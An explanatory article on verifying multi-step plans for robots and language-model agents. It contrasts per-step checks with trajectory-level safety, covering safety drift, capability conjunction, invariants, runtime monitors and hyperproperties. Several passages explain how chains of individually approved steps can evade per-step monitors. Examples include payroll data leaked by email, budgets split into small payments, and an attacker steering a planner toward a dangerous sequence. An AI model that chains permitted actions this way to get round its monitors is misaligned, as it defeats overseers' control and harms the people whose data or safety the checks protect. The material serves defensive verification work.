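# Verifying the safety of multi-step plans when single-step checks are not enough

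## What is the difference between checking a step and checking a plan?

A robot, a self-driving car or an office assistant built on a language model reaches its goal through a series of actions, and it often chooses several of them in advance. Plan verification means establishing that the series as a whole follows the rules the system's designers set, such as avoiding collisions, not leaking files and staying within budget. Most safety mechanisms in use today check one proposed action at a time, approving or refusing it before moving on to the next. Approving every action does not by itself establish that the whole plan is safe. The terms for distinguishing the two kinds of check come partly from robotics and partly from computer security.

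### States, plans and trajectories

A state is everything about an agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. Suppose a delivery robot is rolling along a corridor towards a wall. Its state includes both its distance from the wall and its speed, because what can happen next to a robot 3 metres from the wall depends on whether it is standing still or moving at 2 metres per second. An action is whatever the agent can do in one step. In each half-second step, this robot can speed up, hold its speed or brake. On a dry floor, its weak brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second.

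A plan is a sequence of intended actions, fixed before the agent carries it out, such as braking four times in a row. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. If the robot starts the four-brake plan 3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, it stops 1 metre short of the wall. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the same four actions bring it to the wall at the end of the fourth step, still rolling at 1 metre per second. *A Plan and Its Execution*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, separates the two because the same plan from the same starting point can lead to different futures when nature is unpredictable.

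LaValle's textbook (2020) uses the word "plan" more broadly than this. In *A plan*, the word also covers a rule that gives the action as a function of the state, and *Defining a plan* lists other names for such a rule, including "feedback policy". In machine learning, such a rule is usually called a policy, and it is worth distinguishing from a fixed plan. A robot that follows a policy measures its state before every action, so a slippery floor can change what it does next, whereas a robot that follows a fixed plan brakes four times whatever happens.

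Many machines make a plan, carry out only the first part, then observe again and make a new plan, which engineers call replanning. The safety filter in *Shield-Loco* (2026), built for a four-legged robot, plans five footsteps ahead and replans three times a second. Checking such a machine's plans means checking many sequences that it never finishes. The trajectory it actually follows is made up of the first parts of successive plans.

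The other example is an office agent, a language model with access to a company's files and mail. It may open the payroll file and may send email, but it must not email what it found in the payroll file. Its state includes the text it has read so far. One possible plan is to open the payroll file, write a summary, and email the summary to the team. Schneider (2000) used an earlier version of this example in *Enforceable Security Policies*, with a rule that forbids any Send operation after a FileRead. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) give a modern version in *SafetyDrift*, where reading an internal document is safe and sending an email is safe, but reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email is a data leak.

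### One action or a whole sequence

A per-step check is a function c(s, a) that takes the current state and one proposed action and returns "approve" or "refuse". Ideally, it approves exactly the actions that preserve safety given how the system behaves, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines as the admissible set. In practice, it can use only what is visible at that moment. For the delivery robot, an obvious check refuses any action that would bring the robot into contact with the wall within the next half second. For the office agent, the obvious checks are whether it has permission to open a given file or write to a given address.

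Per-step checks vary a lot in how much information they receive. A check on a software agent may receive only the name of a tool and its arguments, or it may receive a long record. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, according to which a classifier reviews the conversation before each action runs. This is still a per-step check in the sense used here, because each verdict concerns one action, even though the classifier also receives some of the history.

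A trajectory-level property is a requirement on the whole sequence. Mathematically, it is a set P of allowed trajectories, and a trajectory τ is safe when it belongs to P. The requirement may fix an order of events (log in before touching the data), cap a total, or forbid a combination, as with payroll and email. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical agent that violates a rule on the total observation period by bringing forward several discharges, each of them justified. For the delivery robot, P contains every trajectory in which the distance to the wall always stays above zero.

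A plan is a list of actions, so its safety depends on the trajectories it leads to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines plan safety this way. It writes the safety requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and counts a plan as safe if the finite trajectory it leads to satisfies the formula. When the outcome is uncertain, a plan can lead to many trajectories, and a guarantee for the plan has to cover all of them, or all but a stated share.

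Some requirements cannot be checked even by examining a whole trajectory on its own. Schneider uses the word "property" only for a requirement that each execution meets or fails regardless of the others, such as "No Send after FileRead". "Nothing about the payroll leaks out", taken literally, is not a property in this sense. Suppose the agent reads the payroll file and then writes to the team: "No changes this month." Whether that sentence gives anything away depends on what the agent would have written if the figures had been different, and therefore on trajectories that never happened. Mechanisms said to stop leaks therefore enforce a substitute rule. The office agent's substitute forbids any email that carries text or figures from the payroll file. This can be checked from a single trajectory, but it misses a hint given in other words. Schneider's rule against any Send after FileRead would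 block the hint, but it would also block harmless emails, such as an invitation to lunch.

A per-step check can be as rigorous as a trajectory-level check, but its scope is narrower. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a neural network that steers a robot using laser scanner readings and has three outputs (forward, left and right). When an obstacle is directly ahead, "forward" must never get the highest value for any reading within a stated margin of sensor noise. A solver can prove this for the whole range of readings at once, which no amount of test driving could do, but the proof covers only a single decision. The trajectory-level property is that the robot never collides at any time from any of a given set of starting states. Proving it requires knowing how the robot and the corridor behave, as well as the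 network. Only three of the tools and methods compared in the survey analyse more than one step.

Per-step checks are now routine. Software agents ask users to approve individual commands or let a classifier decide, as in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Safety filters on robots block or change movements that would end in a collision. The filter for robot arms in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) restricts an arm to actions inside a safe region around its current configuration.

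In Anthropic's figures, users approve 97% of the prompts about single commands but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people still seem to look harder at a plan than at its steps. When Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Unlike the payroll email, these commands were dangerous on their face, which is the case a per-step check is built for.

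### Three claims about a safe plan

People who call a plan safe may mean that the checker approved every step, so c(sₜ, aₜ) is "approve" for every t. They may mean that the plan is safe if the model is right, so every trajectory the model allows for this plan lies in P. Or they may mean the only thing the people in the corridor care about, which is that the plan is safe in the world, so whatever happens when the agent carries it out will lie in P.

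Even inside the model, approving every step does not guarantee that the plan is safe. Dhodapkar and Pishori define "safety drift" as the case where each action passes a test in its immediate context but the sequence as a whole violates a safety property. The delivery robot, for example, can have every movement approved and still have too little corridor left to stop in.

Even a carefully checked sequence of steps can be unsafe if the model used to check it doesn't match the real system. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) give the example of a water tank. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and picks a flow f, which may drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second or fill it at no more than (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. In the model the level changes at exactly the rate f, and a formal proof shows that the tank never overflows. But the model leaves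 out disturbances in the pipes. If a real pipe delivers more than the controller ordered, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. When the real system does not fit the model, they write, "all bets are off". Their remedy is to compare the system's behaviour with the model while it runs, and to switch to a fallback action when the two differ. This still requires assuming a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model.

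The four-brake plan is safe in a model with a dry floor. If the model instead covers any braking between the wet and dry figures, the plan is no longer safe from 3 metres. To be safe across that whole range, the robot must start braking more than 4 metres from the wall and be ready to keep braking for eight steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes this sort of caution in its definition of a guaranteed-safe system, under which the model should cover every future effect that matters to the safety rule and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. This caution makes the robot slower. A model can also be too pessimistic, so that a plan fails in the model but would have done no harm in the corridor.

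Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods for verifying learned policies assume that the dynamics are known or well approximated. This assumption is harder to justify when the model is a world model, which is learned from data and used by some planners to rate imagined futures. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "predictive safety illusion" for cases where a world model serving as the safety checker makes a confident but wrong prediction, so that a dangerous action appears to be certified safe.

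### Verifying, testing and monitoring

The word "verification" causes confusion because its meaning varies. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) cites an engineering standard under which it covers every technique for showing that a system meets its specification, including testing. Dantas and colleagues likewise classify benchmarks for agents as verification. A narrower sense is more useful for plans, in which verifying means producing a certificate, either a proof or a statistical bound, that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. Model checking, for instance, examines every run that a model of the system allows. Testing means trying a finite number of runs and looking at the results, while monitoring means watching the current run.

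For the delivery robot, verifying means showing that it never reaches the wall from any starting distance and speed in a given set, for any braking strength within a stated range. Testing means sending the robot down the corridor a few hundred times with a foam block at the end. Monitoring means measuring its distance and speed while it moves.

Testing can find faults that nobody thought to put into a model, which is an advantage over proof, but it cannot by itself rule out the faults it missed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is uncertain, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failure, and the usual 95% confidence bound after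 such a record is about three failures per million miles. The estimate also holds only while road conditions stay the same. If other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, the record no longer applies. Stating the assumption that conditions stay the same turns the test result into a statistical certificate, so testing differs from verifying in whether the assumptions are stated rather than in the equipment used.

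Monitoring needs no model of the system because it checks what actually happens, but it has only the part of the trajectory that has occurred so far. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor therefore needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. After the office agent opens the payroll file, the verdict on the payroll rule stays inconclusive through any number of harmless emails. It becomes false when the agent sends an email containing the salaries, which nobody can then recall. It can become true only when the task is over and the agent can send nothing more. To prevent harm, a monitor must step in before the forbidden action, as Schneider's mechanisms do by halting a program that is about to break a rule. It must then judge that one action without information about what the program will do next.

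Checking the plan before it runs avoids this difficulty, but only if a plan exists by then. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards, and most of the 15 need a finite workflow specified in advance. An agent that chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last has no such workflow. For those agents the practical choice is runtime monitoring, which the reviewers rate as the most mature way of enforcing safety rules, with guarantees that cover single steps or short sequences of steps.

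## How can every step pass its check and the plan still be unsafe?

A series of approved actions can break a safety rule even when nobody is attacking the system and the check works as designed. This happens when the rule depends on something the check doesn't receive, such as what the agent did an hour ago, or on something it doesn't test, such as whether the agent will still have a safe move afterwards. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run a compositional authorization failure, which is much the same as the safety drift that Dhodapkar and Pishori describe.

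### Five ways for approved steps to go wrong

In the payroll leak, the missing information is about the past. The check receives only the recipient's address, not a record of whether the agent has opened the payroll file. The order matters, because an agent that emails the team first and opens the file afterwards leaks nothing. Even a log of past actions may not be enough. If the agent has opened a file called notes.txt and is about to write to a customer, whether it may do so depends on what the file contained. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on keeping language-model agents within a policy, makes the general point that two histories with identical actions but different observations can allow different valid continuations.

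Small permitted amounts can also add up to a forbidden total. If an agent may spend €1,000 on a trip and the check blocks any single payment above €400, three payments of €350 all pass and come to €1,050. Similarly, someone who consents to an assistant sharing a few free slots has not agreed to have it share the whole calendar one slot at a time. In a test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded the agreed total in 22 of 60 runs.

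A deadline also limits a total, the time elapsed. A 5G mobile network can reserve part of its capacity, called a slice, for one kind of traffic. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling agent that gradually lowers the priority of the public safety slice. Each reallocation passes its local check, but the slice fails to recover within the time the rules allow. If the local rule lets the agent take up to 5% of the slice's current capacity at a time, fourteen reallocations can leave the slice with less than half of its original capacity.

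In a conjunction, two abilities are harmless separately but dangerous together. An office agent with access to a folder of scanned signatures can do little harm if it cannot create payment orders, and an agent that can create payment orders is fairly harmless if every order needs a signature it doesn't have. An agent with both abilities can forge a signed order, regardless of which it got first.

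A dead end is a state that breaks no rule but has no safe way out. For example, a hospital delivery robot might roll through a self-closing door into a short passage. The door doesn't open from inside the passage. The passage leads to an operating theatre that the robot must not enter, and it is also a fire exit that nothing may block for more than a minute. Going through the door breaks no rule, but a minute later the robot has to break one. Engineers call a state viable if there is at least one safe way to continue from it. Being in the passage is not viable for this robot, and neither is moving along a corridor too fast to stop before the wall.

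In a dead end, the check does eventually reject an action, but it rejects both continuing and waiting, so the robot has no permitted move. Rejecting an action prevents harm only if the system has a safe alternative, and for a physical machine, doing nothing also has consequences. Dead ends are less of a problem for software agents because they can usually halt, although an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

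The last mechanism is a correct check whose result has gone out of date. At nine o'clock the office agent confirms that a mailing list contains only employees. A contractor joins the list at half past nine, and at ten the agent sends the salaries to it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Agents are exposed to it because they rely on tools that other people can change. Lotfi and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which a trusted server replaces a harmless tool definition with a malicious one, and many client programs never check the definition again. In a real case they report, the package postmark-mcp behaved correctly for fifteen releases, so an inspection of any of them would have found nothing wrong. Then one added line made it copy every outgoing email to an attacker. The package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

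Permissions also go out of date. An agent may act on authority it was given for a task that has since ended. Pandey and colleagues therefore require an agent to revalidate delegated authority before using it, and they count this as part of the global policy.

### The common core

The payroll, payment and mailing-list examples have the same formal structure. Let o(s) be the part of the state s that the check receives, so that its verdict on an action a is c(o(s), a). The set of trajectories it admits is

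A = { s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … : c(o(sₜ), aₜ) = approve for every t }.

A contains every possible trajectory built entirely from approved steps. Per-step checking guarantees safety when A lies inside P, the set of safe trajectories. This guarantee can fail when o(s) leaves out something that P depends on.

The smallest counterexample needs one action and two steps. Suppose the only action is "pay €60", the spending limit is €100, and the check receives only the proposed action. One payment is safe, but two exceed the limit. If the check approves the payment once, it approves it every time, because its input is always the same, so A contains the sequence that costs €120. If it refuses the payment, it also blocks the safe single payment. So no check that receives only the action can admit exactly the safe sequences. A counterexample needs at least two steps because, in a one-step plan from a known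 starting state, the check can refuse the action if it is unsafe.

Breaking the payroll rule takes two actions, "read" and then "send". A check that receives only the name of the action can approve both, only one of them, or neither. If it approves both, it allows "read, then send". If it blocks either one, it also blocks something harmless, such as reading the file without sending anything or sending an email without having read the file. A more accurate classifier would not help if it received the same input, because the name of one action doesn't indicate whether the plan also includes the other.

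The argument extends to richer checks. If a check receives the same input after two different histories, it must give the same verdict on the next action in both cases. If its later inputs also depend only on that input and the actions taken, any ending it approves after one history it also approves after the other. Suppose a check approves the plans "read the payroll file, then stop" and "look up the weather, then email the team". If nothing in its input distinguishes the two beginnings, it will also approve "read the payroll file, then email the team", which joins the start of one safe plan to the end of another. To avoid this, a check may treat two histories alike only when the same continuations are valid after both. *Stateful CARS* states this condition exactly, and adding the missing history to the state can meet it.

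When a check is out of date, o(s) returns an earlier value instead of the current one. Dead ends fit the scheme less neatly. A check that tests only whether the next state breaks a rule will let the robot into the passage, even if it receives the whole state, so that o(s) = s. The state contains enough information to predict the trouble, but the test covers only the next step.

Pandey and colleagues define eight kinds of failure and match them to the information a monitor lacks. They compare a series of monitors. The first receives only the proposed action, and later ones add records such as the user's intent, the origin of data and the consent given so far. In their small formal models, the first monitor catches none of the eight kinds, and each later monitor misses fewer than the one before. They acknowledge that how evenly the number falls depends partly on their choice of monitors. A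 designer can still use the series to find out which record a given rule needs.

### Harmless abilities that combine

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a detailed theory of conjunction. It models an AI system as a set of capabilities, meaning anything the system can do or obtain, with rules for how some capabilities lead to others. In an ordinary dependency graph, each arrow runs from one capability to another, so having u is enough to get v. But many real steps need several capabilities at once. In Spera's example, an agent booking a trip to Paris can work out the best price only when it has the traveller's profile, the flight results and the hotel results. This kind of AND-dependency is represented by a hyperedge, an arrow with several starting points, written (S, T). Once the system has every capability in S, it also gains those in T. Capabilities joined by hyperedges form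 a directed hypergraph.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually reach from A. The computation starts with C₀ = A. Each round finds the hyperedges whose inputs S are all in Cᵢ and adds their results T to form Cᵢ₊₁. It stops when a round adds nothing. In the Paris example, an agent that starts with only the ability to interpret the request and retrieve the traveller's profile reaches all twelve capabilities in five rounds. The last is a discounted package, which requires the flight booking, the hotel booking and the insurance together.

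To add safety, Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls a set A safe if cl(A) contains none of them. The central theorem holds that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let u₁ be access to the scanned signatures, u₂ the ability to create payment orders, and f a forged order, which is forbidden. The only hyperedge runs from {u₁, u₂} to {f}. Then

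- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is not.

In a graph whose arrows each have a single starting point, two sets that can't reach f separately can't reach it together, because anything reachable from their union is reachable from a single member of one of them. An auditor who maps a system's dependencies with ordinary arrows will therefore miss failures that arise only from combinations, unless the map has extra nodes that represent those combinations.

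The number of dangerous combinations grows quickly with the number of prerequisites. *Safety as Computation* (2026) takes from this framework a theorem that a hyperedge with k prerequisites produces at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 unsafe pairs if it leads to something forbidden. That is the number of ways to divide the prerequisites between two parties so that neither has them all. Three prerequisites give at least 3 unsafe pairs, and ten give at least 511.

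Checking a given set is fast, because the time needed to compute its closure grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph. One can also quickly check whether a set is a minimal unsafe one, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if it loses any one member, by computing its closure and the closure of each set that results from dropping one member. Spera's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, and so presumably intractable, therefore cannot be right unless P = NP. The error does not affect the three-capability theorem. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, because there may be so many of them. If a forbidden capability needs one item from each of twenty pairs, there are more than a million.

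Spera concedes that the phenomenon is old. Logicians have known about it since at least the 1970s from Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if p and q, then r". Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine small privileges into large ones. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) supports this concession by equating the hypergraph framework with Datalog, an older rule language from database research. Spera also says the counterexample is deliberately minimal, and presents the contribution as a precise treatment of the phenomenon for AI agents, with algorithms for auditing them. A provisional patent covers the methods.

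Spera analysed 900 tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks and found at least one AND-dependency in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3, a collection of agent runs that use several tools, and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG, where tool dependencies are already labelled. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well with each other. Spera acknowledges that the rule may still overcount or undercount dependencies, and that the same team processed both datasets. Results for two further benchmarks were still pending.

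The 42.6% figure measures dependencies, not how often agents do harm. Combining flight prices with hotel prices counts as an AND-dependency, and so does most useful work with several tools. Spera reports no count of trajectories that reached a forbidden capability. Spera also found that a simple workflow planner mishandled 38.2% of the AND-dependencies in runs where tools returned their results at different times. The planner started steps before all their inputs had arrived, which can spoil a booking without endangering anyone. Still, the figures suggest that a safety audit that ignores conjunction would misrepresent the dependencies in a large share of multi-tool tasks.

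The theory leaves out the other four mechanisms. *Safety as Computation* states its main assumption, that a system never loses a capability during the planning period. Under that assumption the order of steps makes no difference, so the closure treats "send, then read" as no safer than "read, then send". If the agent loses access to the signatures before it can create payment orders, the closure still reports danger, which is a false alarm unless the agent kept a copy. The basic framework also doesn't count amounts, so it cannot represent a budget that the agent gradually uses up.

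### Older evidence from security and engineering

Daryl McCullough found a related failure in the late 1980s while working on computers that handle secret and public information together. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) reprints his example and treats a system as secure if nothing a public user observes rules out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

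Systems A and B are each secure on their own. System A receives and emits secret signals. It eventually emits the public signal "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on how many secret signals have passed in or out before the stop. A public observer learns nothing about the secret inputs from "odd" or "even", because A can emit an extra secret signal at any time, which changes the count. System B follows the same rule, except that it receives the stop signal from outside.

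When the two systems are connected, each one's secret outputs go to the other, and A's stop signal also stops B. Every secret signal that passes between them adds one to both counts, so if no secret input arrives from outside, both systems must output the same word. If one outputs "odd" and the other "even", a public observer can conclude that someone has entered secret data. The weakness is in B, which does not control when it stops. If a secret input arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send another signal to hide it.

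McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, secret inputs must not change anything in the system that affects its later public behaviour. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems yields a restrictive system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) then proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, survives composition as long as there is no feedback between the components. They also gave a way of connecting components that preserves noninterference when there is feedback, as there is between A and B. Safe parts can therefore guarantee a safe whole for some properties and some ways of connecting the parts.

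The parallel with plans is only partial, because McCullough's components run side by side while the steps of a plan follow one another. Pandey and colleagues apply the idea to agents with a rule about purpose. A scheduling assistant may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The free slots are the same in both runs, so only a comparison of the two runs shows that the choice depended on the private reason, as with the hint about the payroll.

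The rule requires any two runs with the same permitted information to disclose the same thing. A single run always satisfies this rule on its own, so a monitor that checks runs one at a time provably cannot catch a violation without also raising false alarms. Designers can tolerate false alarms or compare several runs, either during operation or in a later audit. They can also prevent violations by generating each message from the permitted information alone, but this requires an extra run and loses whatever usefulness the private details would have added.

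Accidents led safety engineers to think about whole systems. According to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, aerospace engineers created the field of system safety in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the United States was building. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the central claim of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, that safety is "a system property, not a component property". Accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work to specification. In a chemical reactor, for instance, cooling water may have to flow whenever catalyst enters the vessel. The reactor can overheat if the software opens the catalyst valve before the water valve, even if both valves open on command.

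Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* includes social and organisational structures among the causes of accidents. The state relevant to checking a plan may therefore extend well beyond the machine. For example, whether it is safe to start a pump can depend on whether the night shift told the day shift that someone is working on the pipe.

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on robots with world models, call the general problem "trajectory-level non-compositionality" and connect it to how such robots plan. A planner scores whole imagined futures and acts on the best one, so the robot follows the highest-scoring sequence among those that pass a per-step check. An attacker who cannot get a dangerous step past the check can instead try to make a dangerous sequence of permitted steps score highest.

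## When is a check at every step enough?

A check at every step is enough when no sequence of approved steps is harmful, because then neither a planner nor an attacker who steers it can pick a harmful one. Some checks guarantee this by testing for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every approved step preserves, and by always leaving the system at least one approved next action. Such a check certifies plans of any length.

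### The induction proof

Let I be a set of states, and suppose that

- the starting state is in I;
- no state in I breaks the safety rule;
- from a state in I, an approved action can lead only to another state in I;
- in every state in I, the check approves at least one action.

Then every trajectory built from approved steps is safe. The starting state s₀ is in I. If sₜ is in I and the check approves aₜ, then sₜ₊₁ is in I. By induction, every state on the trajectory is in I, so none breaks the rule. This argument holds for plans of any length and for any planner, even a careless or malicious one.

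The proof doesn't use the last condition, which is there to rule out dead ends.

Control theorists call a set like I forward invariant. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes verifying safety as the search for such a set within the allowed states, ideally one that includes all of them. Often the set must leave some allowed states out, as it does for a robot with weak brakes.

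### A robot that can always stop

A second robot, faster than the delivery robot, is driving at 6 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second each second, and the check runs once a second. By the formula v²/(2b), it needs 36/4 = 9 metres to stop, so it has one metre to spare.

A check that rejects only actions that would cause a collision within the next second will approve another second at full speed, because the robot ends that second 4 metres from the wall. But the robot needs 9 metres to stop, so even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

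The check "no collision in this step" can be replaced with "after this step, the distance d to the wall is at least v²/(2b)", which is the distance the robot needs to stop. Another second at full speed would fail this check, because it would leave 4 metres and the robot would need 9. A second of braking slows the robot to 4 metres per second and uses up 5 metres. This passes the check, because 5 metres remain and the robot needs only 4. Two more seconds of braking stop it one metre from the wall.

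The new check meets the conditions of the proof. The robot starts 10 metres from the wall and needs 9 to stop. If d is at least v²/(2b) at the end of a step, the robot has not passed the wall, and because it only drives forwards, it cannot have hit the wall during that step. The check preserves this condition by rejecting every action that would break it.

It remains to show that the check never refuses to let the robot brake. If the robot brakes for a time t, it covers vt − bt²/2 metres. Its stopping distance becomes

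(v − bt)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) − (vt − bt²/2),

which has shrunk by exactly the distance covered. The margin d − v²/(2b) therefore stays the same while the robot brakes, and if it was not negative before, it is not negative afterwards.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a more realistic version with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their robot drives along curves and has to avoid any number of obstacles. The invariant is almost the same, with "more than" in place of "at least", so that the robot cannot come to rest touching the obstacle. In their model the robot may always brake. It may accelerate only if

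d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time until its next decision. The extra term covers what the robot might do before it can decide again. For the robot above, with A at 1 metre per second squared and ε at one second, the required distance is 18.75 metres. The proof treats all these quantities as symbols, so it holds for every value of them. It does need some bound ε, because a controller that may wait forever might never brake.

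### Adding history to the state

The payroll rule depends on the past, so no invariant on the agent's current position in its files and mail will capture it. We can fix this by adding the relevant past to the state. Schneider does this with a small automaton that runs alongside the program. For the office agent, the automaton has two states, "not read" and "read". It starts in "not read", moves to "read" when the agent opens the payroll file, and never moves back. The augmented state is the pair (s, q), where s is the ordinary state and q is the automaton's state.

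The check now receives q and the proposed action. It approves every action when q is "not read", and every action except sending when q is "read". If the plan is to open the payroll file, write a summary and email it, the check approves the first two steps and refuses the email. If the plan is to email the team and then open the file, it approves both steps. With this one extra bit of input, the check allows exactly the trajectories in which the agent sends no email after reading the file. The invariant is that the agent has sent no email since opening the file, and the agent always has an approved action available because it can stop.

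Enforcing a budget takes a larger automaton whose state is the amount spent so far. With a limit of €1,000, the state is €700 after two payments of €350, so the check blocks a third. If amounts are in whole euros, the automaton needs 1,001 states, one for each total from €0 to €1,000. Some rules need memory that grows without limit, such as Schneider's example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He expects practical policies to need only a modest amount of storage.

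When there are many rules, each can have its own automaton. Twenty rules with two states each have 2²⁰ combined states, a little over a million. A monitor that only follows the current run still has little to do, because it stores twenty bits and updates twenty small automata. Schneider shows that monitors running in tandem enforce all their rules together. Proving something about every combined state, such as that the agent never gets stuck, is harder because the proof must cover all of these states in combination with every state of the surroundings.

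Adding rules can leave a robot stuck. In the closed passage, the rule about the operating theatre and the rule about the fire exit each leave the hospital robot a way out, but together they leave none. Combining rules therefore preserves the safety each one provides, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will always have a permitted next action.

An automaton also depends on its labels being complete. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hidden deep inside it, and the designer must label every one as "send". An office agent that cannot email might still leak the salaries by writing them into a shared calendar entry or into a web address that it fetches. The program must also be unable to alter the automaton, which is a real concern when an agent can run commands on the machine that stores the check's record.

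### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

An invariant on an augmented state can express any requirement that nothing bad ever happens, but not a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines both kinds of requirement for infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σ₀…σᵢ that no continuation can repair, so σ₀…σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P.

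"The robot never touches the wall" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually delivers the parcel" is a liveness property. "The robot delivers the parcel without touching the wall" is neither, but it combines the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof takes the smallest safety property P̄ that contains P, and lets L be the set of all runs except those in P̄ but not in P. The runs in both P̄ and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because, if some beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in P̄ but not in P. Removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

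Induction on an invariant proves the safety half. The liveness half needs a different proof, based on a quantity that keeps decreasing but can't do so forever, such as the number of corridors left before the ward. A proof of the safety half alone may be of very little use to the person waiting for the parcel, because a robot that never leaves its charging station also keeps clear of the wall. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport gives the example of programs that must not enter a critical section at the same time. They meet this requirement trivially if none of them ever enters it.

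Schneider showed that monitors that work by halting a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor evaluates each run separately and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It also cannot allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program might end before that step.

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting. The fire exit rule also counts seconds, so the hospital robot needs a check that can make it move as well as one that can make it stop. Monitors that can insert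 or suppress actions can enforce more properties than those that can only halt, but a robot must be physically able to carry out the inserted action in time.

### Requirements that compare runs

Secrecy falls outside this scheme because a leak, such as the hint about the payroll, cannot be detected from a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such requirements in general. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its possible runs is one of these allowed sets.

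Their example is a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. It can output 0 or 1 whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. A system that always outputs h leaks it, even though every one of its runs is also a run of the first system. Removing runs can therefore break the requirement that possible outputs be independent of the secret, whereas it can never break a safety property. This is awkward for per-step checks, which work by removing runs. A check that refused every output except h would create the leak.

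Some of these requirements become ordinary ones if the state covers several runs at once. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safe if k finite runs are always enough to show a violation. They proved that a system has such a hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, run side by side as one system, have a corresponding safety property. For the payroll, the requirement might be that two runs that differ only in salaries send the same emails. The state of the combined system is a pair (s, s′), and the invariant is that both copies have sent the same emails so far.

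An office could run a second copy of the agent with a dummy payroll file and hold back any email that differs between the two. That doubles the computation. It would also stop many harmless emails, because a language model that picks its words at random rarely writes the same email twice, even from the same files. To avoid this, both copies would at least have to use the same random numbers.

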